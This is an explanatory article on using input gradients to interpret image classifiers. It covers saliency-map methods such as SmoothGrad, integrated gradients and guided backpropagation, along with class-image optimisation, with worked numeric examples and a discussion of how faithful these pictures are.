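# Input gradients for visualising the features image classifiers use

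## Scores, gradients and how a picture is made from them

An image classifier takes in a picture and gives a score to each class in a fixed list, such as cat, dog and ship. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on weights, often many millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures. Nobody can tell by reading the weights which properties of a picture lead to a given answer. One common way to look for these properties is to compute the input gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Researchers can arrange the derivatives in the shape of the image and view them as a picture, or use them to decide how to alter the image.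 They disagree about how far the resulting pictures show the features that the classifier uses.

### Pixels, logits and probabilities

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. Listing these numbers in one column gives a vector. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each becomes a vector with 3,072 entries. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and changing one entry moves the point along one axis.

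The score a classifier gives a class is called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so they are hard to read on their own, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Stanford University's lecture *Image Classification* (2025) gives an example with logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Softmax takes their exponentials, 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. This keeps the order of the scores, so, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, you can find the highest-scoring class without softmax. But softmax matters for gradients, because each probability depends on every logit. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities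 unchanged.

### Backpropagation to the pixels

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on a labelled picture, called the loss. This is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right class. If the picture in the Stanford example shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04. The training program works out how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.

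Backpropagation finds all those derivatives in one backward sweep. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) illustrates this with the function f = (x + y) · z, where x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass gives 3 for the sum and −12 for the product. The backward pass starts at the output with a derivative of 1. At the multiplication, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the sum receives −4 and z receives 3. Addition passes the −4 unchanged to both x and y. Raising x by 0.01 therefore lowers f by 0.04. A deep network has far more steps, but at each one the program multiplies the derivative passed back from the later steps by the derivative of that step.

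This procedure works the same way whether x is a weight or a pixel. *Backpropagation*, a chapter of MIT course notes, treats both weights and data as inputs to a chain of functions, and concludes that one can optimise the data just as one optimises the weights. Ordinary training has no reason to do this, since nobody wants to alter the training pictures. Zemel's Columbia lecture *Interpretability* starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which was always available but neglected, and which reflects how sensitive the model is to changes in its input.

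Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight and shows how to change the classifier while the picture stays fixed. To make a picture from a gradient, people mostly differentiate a logit with respect to the pixels instead. The result has one entry per pixel value and describes how the classifier, with its weights fixed, would respond to a different picture.

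### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier with four input pixels, two classes called A and B, and a single layer is small enough to work through by hand. It computes each class's logit by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products. In this example, every pixel is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists each class's weights and the differences between them.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
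|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights of B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A minus B | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The logit of A is 1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the logit of B is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. Softmax gives A a probability of about 0.38 and B about 0.62, so the classifier predicts B.

Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 adds 0.2 to A's logit, whatever the other pixels are. The derivative is 2, which is simply the weight, and the same holds for the rest: the input gradient of each logit is that class's row of weights. (The gradient of A's logit with respect to A's weights is the picture itself, 0.5 four times over. Each factor's derivative is the other factor, as in Nerrise's example.)

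The choice between the classes depends only on the difference between the logits, whose gradient is the last row, (1, −2, 0, 0). Pixel 4 doesn't affect this difference because it changes both logits equally. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the logits to 1.00 and 1.50 but leaves A's probability at 0.38. A picture of A's logit gradient would show pixel 4 as more important than pixel 3, though neither affects the choice. It would also rank pixel 1 above pixel 2, although pixel 2 has twice the effect on the choice. In the picture for B, pixel 1 has a positive derivative, but brightening it makes B less probable because A's logit rises twice as much as B's.

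One could differentiate the probability instead. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives the softmax rule, under which A's probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), and with B's logit at minus the product of the two probabilities. Both rates have size 0.235 here, so the gradient of A's probability is about (0.24, −0.47, 0, 0), which is the last row scaled down. For many classes, the gradient of a class's probability is that probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, so anything that raises all the logits equally cancels. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives this formula for features inside a network.

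Using the probability also has a drawback, because its gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is nearly certain. At p = 0.999, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for a different reason. They were generating images of a class and wanted the program to concentrate on that class, but it can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Recent work such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still differentiates the logit of the predicted class. A picture made this way corresponds to one of the upper rows of the table and doesn't by itself show which pixels separate the class from other classes.

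### Deep networks and the local linear approximation

The four-pixel classifier has the same input gradient for every picture, but a deep network does not, because it has nonlinear functions between its layers. Without them, two layers that only multiply and add would be equivalent to one. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. On the backward pass, a ReLU passes the derivative where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The picture determines which ReLUs receive positive inputs, so the gradient depends on the picture too.

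Simonyan and colleagues carried the simple case over to deep networks with a first-order Taylor approximation. Near a given picture x₀, the logit S of a class behaves almost like that of a linear classifier:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + g · (x − x₀)

Here g is the input gradient at x₀, and the dot means multiplying each pixel's change by its derivative and adding up the products. The gradient has the same role as the weights did before. It is large at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

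For a smooth, curved function, the approximation's error is tiny close to the picture and at first grows faster than the distance from it. In the four-pixel example, when pixel 2 is lowered by 0.1, the approximation gives A a probability of 0.4245, against a true value of 0.4256. When pixel 2 is lowered by 0.5, to black, the approximation gives 0.613, against a true value of 0.622. Making the change five times as large therefore makes the error about ten times as large.

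ReLU networks behave differently, and the linear approximation can fail more badly. Their logits are exactly linear until a gate opens or closes, when the slope jumps. Suppose a logit contains the term 3 · max(0, x − 0.6) and the pixel x is at 0.5. The derivative of the term is zero there, so the approximation predicts that the term has no effect at any brightness. At x = 0.9, however, the term adds 0.9 to the logit. The derivative is correct at 0.5 but does not reflect the change in slope at 0.6. A small value in a gradient picture is therefore weak evidence that a pixel does not matter.

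### Gradients as explanations of single decisions

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient as an explanation before deep networks became the main method for image recognition. Methods at the time mostly ranked features by their importance across a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues wanted to know which features mattered in a single case. For two classes, they defined the explanation as the gradient of the positive class's probability at that case. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

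They tried this on handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, with a classifier trained on 47 twos and 53 eights. For many of the twos, the explanation highlighted the strokes the digit lacked to be an eight. They then edited the digits in equal steps along that fixed direction. Some twos turned into eights, while several eights never became twos. These edits are stronger evidence than a sensible-looking picture, because they show how the direction changes the digit. However, their classifier, a support vector machine, gave no probabilities, so they fitted a second model to its predictions and used that model's gradients. The two models disagreed on only 2% of the test digits, but models that agree on labels can still have different gradients.

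Their stronger evidence comes from chemistry. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, describing each one by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. Nine of ten substructures known to be toxic had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract toxicity had negative ones. One toxic substructure, the epoxide, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't make steroids toxic, but a ranking over the whole dataset would have hidden this exception. The result was readable because each entry of the gradient vector corresponded to a substructure that chemists have a name for. But a single pixel has no such meaning, so a person looking at an image's gradient has to recognise a pattern across many derivatives, and may see one that plays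 no part in the decision.

Baehrens and colleagues described cases where the method fails. In one, three clusters of points lie along a line, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero, even though position along the line alone determines the class. Second derivatives can recover the relevant axis there, but they are also zero where the probability is completely flat. Near the edge of the training data, some of the model's gradients pointed away from all the data, though those gradients were very short.

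### Three kinds of picture, and where they can lead

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, displays the input gradient of one image, or a quantity computed from it, pixel by pixel. To make a class image, a program repeatedly changes pixels in the direction that raises the score of a chosen class until the score is high. A class path is a series of images that starts with an image of one class and ends with one that the classifier assigns to another class, as in Baehrens and colleagues' work with digits.

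People hope to find cues in these pictures. A cue is any property of an image that changes the classifier's output, whether or not a person would expect it to. A spurious cue is one that occurs with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Krishna (2025), in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture, describes a classifier that was meant to distinguish wolves from dogs but instead detected snow.

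The class image and the class path both move away from the original picture, and most of the pixel arrays they could reach look like static rather than a photograph. Natural images lie near what researchers call the data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Training pictures come from there, so training does little to determine how the classifier behaves elsewhere. The input gradient still has an entry for every pixel, and nothing ensures that following it leads to images near the manifold.

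An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives a different answer. Krishna's method is to take any image, pick a wrong class, and repeatedly modify the image to raise that class's score until the network misclassifies it. One would make a class path the same way, but the two differ in what a person sees at the end.

Tiny changes can do this because their effects add up over many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the derivative of the logit with respect to each value has a magnitude of only 0.001, and each value moves by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the logit. By the linear approximation, each change adds 0.00001 to the logit, for a total of about 1.5. This multiplies the odds of the class by about 4.5 if the other logits don't change.

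Adversarial training is the standard way to train a classifier so that small changes to the pixels do not change its output much. At each step, the program alters the training images, within a small limit, to increase the loss, and then trains the classifier to give the altered images their correct labels. It uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to alter the images and the gradient with respect to the weights to update the classifier. Classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes, by this method or another, are called robust, and those without such training are called standard.

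### Sensitivity and use

An adversarial example is consistent with a correct gradient, because the gradient gave a direction in which the output would change, and it did. The doubt is about whether a picture made from gradients is faithful, meaning that it shows what influences the classifier's output on the images people care about.

A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of AI-written lecture notes with working code, shows that the parts of an image the score is sensitive to can differ from the parts that led to the answer. A network learned to tell cats from automobiles on photographs in which every automobile had a white square in the top-left corner. It scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it, so it clearly relied on the square. The brightest point of the gradient map fell inside the square on 96% of marked images,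 and in the same corner on 56% of unmarked images. This is reasonable as a measure of sensitivity, because painting a white square in that corner would have changed the score. But the corner of an unmarked image contains only ordinary background, so the map would mislead a viewer who took it to show what in the photograph led to the answer, unless the missing square counts as evidence for a cat.

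A tidy map can misrepresent what the network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two methods that take gradients at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels. Grad-CAM++ gave compact maps that closely followed the fingers, while the older Grad-CAM gave maps that covered the whole hand and somewhat beyond. When the researchers kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked and masked the rest, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. They concluded that the network was using the wider area and that the sharper maps were less faithful. Masked photographs are some way off the data manifold, however, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the mask rather than to the missing evidence.

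*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) accepts that gradient maps are fast and useful for inspecting a model, but argues that finding out what the model relies on also requires changing the image and running the classifier again. Any gradient picture therefore needs evidence that the pattern a person sees in it corresponds to a cue, and that changing this cue in ordinary images would change the classifier's predictions.

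## Gradient maps of a single image

The input gradient of a colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues turned these into a single picture in a few steps, and most later gradient maps are variations on their method.

### The recipe of 2013

Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, part of a large labelled collection called ImageNet. They ran it on a photograph, picked the class with the highest score, and made one backward pass from that class's logit to the pixels. Then they dropped the minus signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three values:

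M = max(|∂S/∂R|, |∂S/∂G|, |∂S/∂B|)

Here S is the logit, and R, G and B are the pixel's colour values. A pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets the value 0.05, which the map shows as brightness. Each published map is an average over ten crops and mirror images of the photograph, so it is probably smoother than a map from a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by entering the localisation contest of ILSVRC-2013, an annual ImageNet competition. A program had five guesses per photograph, each consisting of a class and a box around the object. They sampled the object's colours at the brightest 5% of a map's pixels and the background's at the dimmest 30%. A segmentation program then divided the whole photograph into foreground and background by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

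In 2013 this gave a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network trained without boxes. The winner, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Their own entry of the year before, an older kind of model also trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0%. Some of the new network's errors were unrelated to the maps, because a guess with the wrong class counts as an error wherever its box is. On a separate set of photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the right class 17.7% of the time. If the contest photographs were about as hard, roughly a third of those it classified correctly still got a bad box.

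### Finding the object and finding the cue

An accurate bounding box is weak evidence that a map shows what the classifier uses. Simonyan and colleagues used colour segmentation because they expected a map to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so much of the box's outline comes from the segmentation program. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle, so even a vague map would give a fairly accurate box.

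Even a map that lies entirely on the object may mark the wrong part of it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the score more than covering the text did. A map marking either the text or the wheel would count as correct if the test were whether it fell inside a box around the car. In another photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the classifier's answer to "tennis ball".

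Conversely, a map can be right to mark something outside the object. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature that responded to the grass behind several different objects. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an image of a cabbage butterfly where the map also marked the leaf. They point out that the context may contribute to the prediction, in which case a score based on the box would penalise a correct map.

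### Why raw maps look noisy

Most raw gradient maps show scattered bright dots, somewhat denser around the object. One possible reason is that many isolated pixels do influence the score. Adversarial examples make this plausible, since they work by adding up such small influences.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give another explanation in *SmoothGrad*. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network gave the right class at every step, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply relative to the largest derivative in the map. The derivatives jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off as the image changes. On this account, the raw map is correct for the exact photograph but gives little information about images even slightly different from it.

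Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed instead that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and leave traces in the map. They applied a threshold to the backward signal at every layer, which produces cleaner maps but may also remove something the classifier uses. It is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025).

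### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' own remedy was to add random noise to the photograph many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Here g is the input gradient, n is the number of copies, and each εₖ is a fresh array of Gaussian noise. They got the clearest maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

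The term 3 · max(0, x − 0.6) from the previous section shows the effect. When the pixel x is 0.5, the ordinary derivative is zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 16% of the copies have x above 0.6, where the derivative is 3, so the average is about 0.48. SmoothGrad's result is therefore nonzero even though the slope begins slightly above the pixel's actual value. Averaging can also hide a pixel's effect. If a derivative is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the rest, the average is zero, even though the pixel affects the score in every copy.

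The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, but they had no record of which features the network used, so they couldn't check the maps against it. They noted that the sharpening might have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. SmoothGrad also computes its gradients on images with added noise, which an ordinary classifier may process differently from clean ones.

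### Gradient times input

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity. To estimate how much a pixel contributes to the score, one can multiply its derivative by its value:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This product can rank inputs differently from the derivative alone. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula for the value of two investments after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total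 and the second $10,000.

In a deep network, gradient times input is exact only as far as the linear approximation holds, and setting every pixel to zero changes a photograph a great deal. An inactive ReLU also passes back a derivative of zero, even when its inactivity affects the output. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns rather than just one. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, found both.

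Multiplication has a further drawback for images, because some of the sharpness it adds to maps comes from the photograph. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even where the gradient has no edge. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that if black pixels have the value zero, a black ball on a white background can never show up. Many programs first subtract the average colour from every image, in which case pixels of that colour disappear instead.

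### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat spots by collecting gradients along a whole line of images. The line starts at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and ends at the photograph x, so it passes through brighter and brighter copies of the photograph. Pixel i gets

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output for the class and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is simply the pixel's average derivative along the line.

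"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example with one input and one ReLU: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero even though the function has risen by 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives 1, the function's full rise.

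The values for all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′).

Even when the total is correct, there is more than one reasonable way to divide it among the pixels. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and final values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the final values. Another rule, from economics, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be raised and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They argue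 that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to meet certain conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer new sets of conditions that do single the method out, but meeting those conditions doesn't establish whether the method finds the cue in a photograph.

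Ancona and colleagues tested several such methods by setting pixels to zero and comparing the change in the score with the sum of those pixels' values on the map. For one image of a handwritten zero, ranking the pixels by the effect of removing each on its own was a better guide than integrated gradients for about the first 20 removals, but integrated gradients were better after that. They also proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel can't represent effects that depend on several pixels at once.

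### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus built the DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit inside a network. They set all the other units in that layer to zero and worked back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. At pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the DeconvNet put each value back where the maximum had been. It then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's filters in reverse.

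Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through if the ReLU's input was positive, whereas the DeconvNet lets it through if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) requires both conditions and calls the resulting method guided backpropagation. The table gives the signal each method passes back.

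| Signal arriving from later layers | ReLU's input | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the signal of −2 means that raising this unit would lower the score. Guided backpropagation discards such negative signals at every layer. The resulting pictures are sharp, with clear outlines of eyes and fur, but they are no longer gradients of any score, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted that the method does not compute a true gradient.

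### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that the outlines come mostly from the photograph. Their proof concerns a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It compares many filters w with each small patch y of the image, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them up with weights v to make a logit. For each patch, guided backpropagation gives the sum, over all the filters, of

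max(0, v) · w · [1 if w · y > 0, otherwise 0]

The factor max(0, v) appears because the method drops negative signals, and the bracket appears because a ReLU passes a signal back only if it fired. With many filters, the sum is close to its average. Because the weights v are independent of the filters, this average equals the average of max(0, v), which is positive, times the average of the filters that fired.

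Those filters all point at least slightly in the direction of the patch, since w · y is positive for each of them. In every other direction they are equally likely to point either way, so those parts cancel. What is left points along y, so it looks like the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives an approximate copy of the image, whichever class is chosen. The ordinary gradient uses v instead of max(0, v). Since v averages to zero, the copy of the patch cancels too and only noise remains.

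The argument holds only if there are enough filters to cover the directions in which a patch can vary, which is easy when patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand filters. When they connected every unit to the whole image instead, even 70,000 units produced a worse copy of the image than 64 small filters did.

The argument is looser for trained networks, because their weights are not random. Their early filters often respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, leaving a partial copy of the image that looks like a tidy drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, a network widely used at the time. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for different classes. The picture barely changed when they altered a photograph of a panda just enough for the network to classify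 it as a busby, a tall fur hat, though the ordinary gradient map changed a great deal. The picture also stayed much the same when they randomised only the last layers, an early example of the weight-randomisation tests that others developed.

This is good evidence against reading a guided picture as an explanation of one class rather than another, but weaker evidence in favour of the ordinary gradient. Over 10,000 images, ordinary maps for two random classes differed far more than guided ones did. This was also true in a network with random weights, where no map could show a learned feature, so the difference could come from noise.

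### How to read a map

**Sign.** A map of absolute values shows where the score is sensitive but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower it. For white digits on black, the sign is easy to read. In ordinary photographs, it depends on the surroundings. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can give opposite signs. Absolute values made their ImageNet maps clearer but hid evidence against the class. Combining the colour channels loses more information. If a pixel's red derivative is 0.05 and its green one is −0.05, the classifier is reacting to hue, but the map shows only a bright dot. The SmoothGrad code in Fleuret's lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, averages the signed gradients and takes absolute values only at the end. Taking them first would keep fluctuations that should cancel.

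**Clipping and colour scale.** A few pixels often have much larger derivatives than the rest, which can make the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same brightness and hides any differences among them. Together, those pixels could fill a square about 22 pixels wide, large enough for a small watermark. Most programs also stretch each map to fill the colour scale, so a photograph whose pixels hardly affect the score can produce a map as bright as any other. To compare two photographs, both maps must use the same scale.

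With a black baseline, integrated gradients give black pixels a value of zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, however much the classifier depends on a dark shape. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. A baseline must also be free of hidden signals. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an adversarial example used as the baseline may score near zero for the class and still leave traces in the map. One way to avoid choosing a baseline is to start from a blurred copy of the photograph and sharpen it step by step, as The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* describes. The map then shows the effect of adding detail, so a cue that survives blurring, such as a large patch of colour, may receive low values.

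A map of one logit includes pixels that raise every class's logit equally, like pixel 4 in the four-pixel example. To see why the classifier chose wolf over dog, one can subtract the dog logit from the wolf logit and differentiate the result. This removes effects common to both logits, so fur may disappear from the map even if the network relies on it to rule out a truck. Subtracting one map of absolute values from the other gives a different result. If a pixel's derivative is 0.3 for the wolf logit and −0.3 for the dog logit, the derivative of their difference is 0.6, but the absolute values cancel to zero.

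None of these choices changes what the underlying derivative means. A bright pixel in a plain gradient map is one where a small change would affect the score. The feature that would affect it may be absent from the photograph, as in Birchfield's experiment with the white square.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods are still used, as is Grad-CAM, which works on feature maps inside the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies SmoothGrad, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 copies, to maps of how pixels in training images influence later predictions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line from the baseline to the image in integrated gradients with other paths. Completeness holds for any such path, so the total cannot be used to choose the best one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a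 review, reports that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce relatively high-resolution maps but, like plain gradients, can give zero to an input that changed the prediction.

Work that measures faithfulness by masking parts of an image now tends to use gradient maps as baselines. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, for example, compares against both the plain gradient map of 2013 and integrated gradients.

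## Images optimised to raise a class score

Programs make class images by gradient ascent. They change the pixel values slightly in the direction of the input gradient, recompute the gradient for the new image, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike a gradient map, the result isn't tied to one photograph, so people have used it to look for what a classifier has learned about a whole class, such as gorillas.

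### From single units to classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called the method activation maximisation. They tried it on units in networks trained without class labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. Starting from random pixels, they followed the gradient of one unit's activation until it stopped rising. Larger pixel values alone can often raise an activation, so after every step they rescaled the image, treated as a vector, to the average length of the training images. Most of the nine random starts gave roughly the same pattern for a unit, which surprised them because the activation of a unit in a deep layer could have many separate peaks. When they increased the patch size from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the runs no longer produced one common pattern.

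Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the classes of their ImageNet network. They looked for an image x that maximises

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

Here S is the class's logit, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large values. Their network had learned from images centred on zero, so they started with every pixel at zero and added the average training image back at the end. Each step of plain gradient ascent on this objective is

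x ← x + η(g − 2λx)

where g is the input gradient of the logit at the current image and η is a small step size. The second term pulls every pixel back towards the average, so a pixel stays far from it only if the gradient keeps pushing it there.

With λ = 1, η = 0.1 and class A of the four-pixel classifier, the first step from zero gives (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.05) and the second gives (0.36, −0.18, 0, 0.09). The image approaches (1, −0.5, 0, 0.25), which is half A's weights. A linear classifier always has a single peak like this, and every starting image leads to it. A deep network can have many peaks, so the starting image affects which one the program reaches.

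The penalty was enough to give images with some recognisable parts, such as dog faces and fox ears, often repeated across the picture.

### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because an image can also raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. Suppose one class has a logit of 2 and 999 others have logits of 0. Its probability is 0.7%. Lowering all the other logits to −5 raises the probability to 52%, although the class's own logit hasn't changed. The image could then consist mostly of evidence against other classes. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

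*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also reports better-looking images from logits, but suggests that softmax may just make the optimisation harder. In either case, a clearer image doesn't necessarily show more about how the classifier chooses between classes. For example, a logit image of class A includes pixel 4, which raises both classes' scores equally, while an image optimised for the probability of class A leaves it out.

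### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, removed the penalty and maximised the probability. They used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise. The resulting images could reach 99.99% confidence, though people mostly couldn't recognise them. On 50,000 real photographs, the same network's median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for those it classified correctly. A high score therefore doesn't show that an image resembles the class.

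Such images can also be produced without gradient ascent. "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports a search that used no gradients, but made random changes and kept any that raised a class's probability. When the search altered each pixel separately, it reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When it built images from regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes, the median confidence over all classes was 88%.

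Many of the patterned images did contain features of the class. The one for "starfish" had orange on blue, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the classifier only having to separate the classes from each other. It divides the space of pixel arrays among them, and a class's region can be far larger than the part where photographs of that class lie. An image deep inside the region needs only features that distinguish the class, which can be a small part of what a person would expect to see.

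Retraining an ImageNet classifier with 9,000 of these images as a separate class lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But with handwritten digits, the program still found new unrecognisable images after 15 rounds of retraining.

Without constraints, gradient ascent mostly produces fine detail that looks like static. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues offer a tentative explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). In the first layer, filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for fine edges. For both to influence the next layer equally, the fine filters need larger weights, and these weights multiply the gradient on the backward pass. Olah and colleagues point to another cause. Many networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, which leaves a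 checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

### Decay, blur and clipping

Researchers therefore added constraints to keep the image away from static. Yosinski and colleagues put theirs into a function r that cleans up the image slightly after every step:

x ← r(x + ηg)

They tried four such functions. Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty and prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Blurring removes fine detail, but it also weakens real edges, so a class image made with strong blur can't show that a classifier relies on fine texture. The third function sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The fourth does the same to the pixels with the smallest gradient times input, an estimate of how much each contributes to the score. Both leave the background empty, which could mislead a viewer into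 thinking that the classifier ignores backgrounds.

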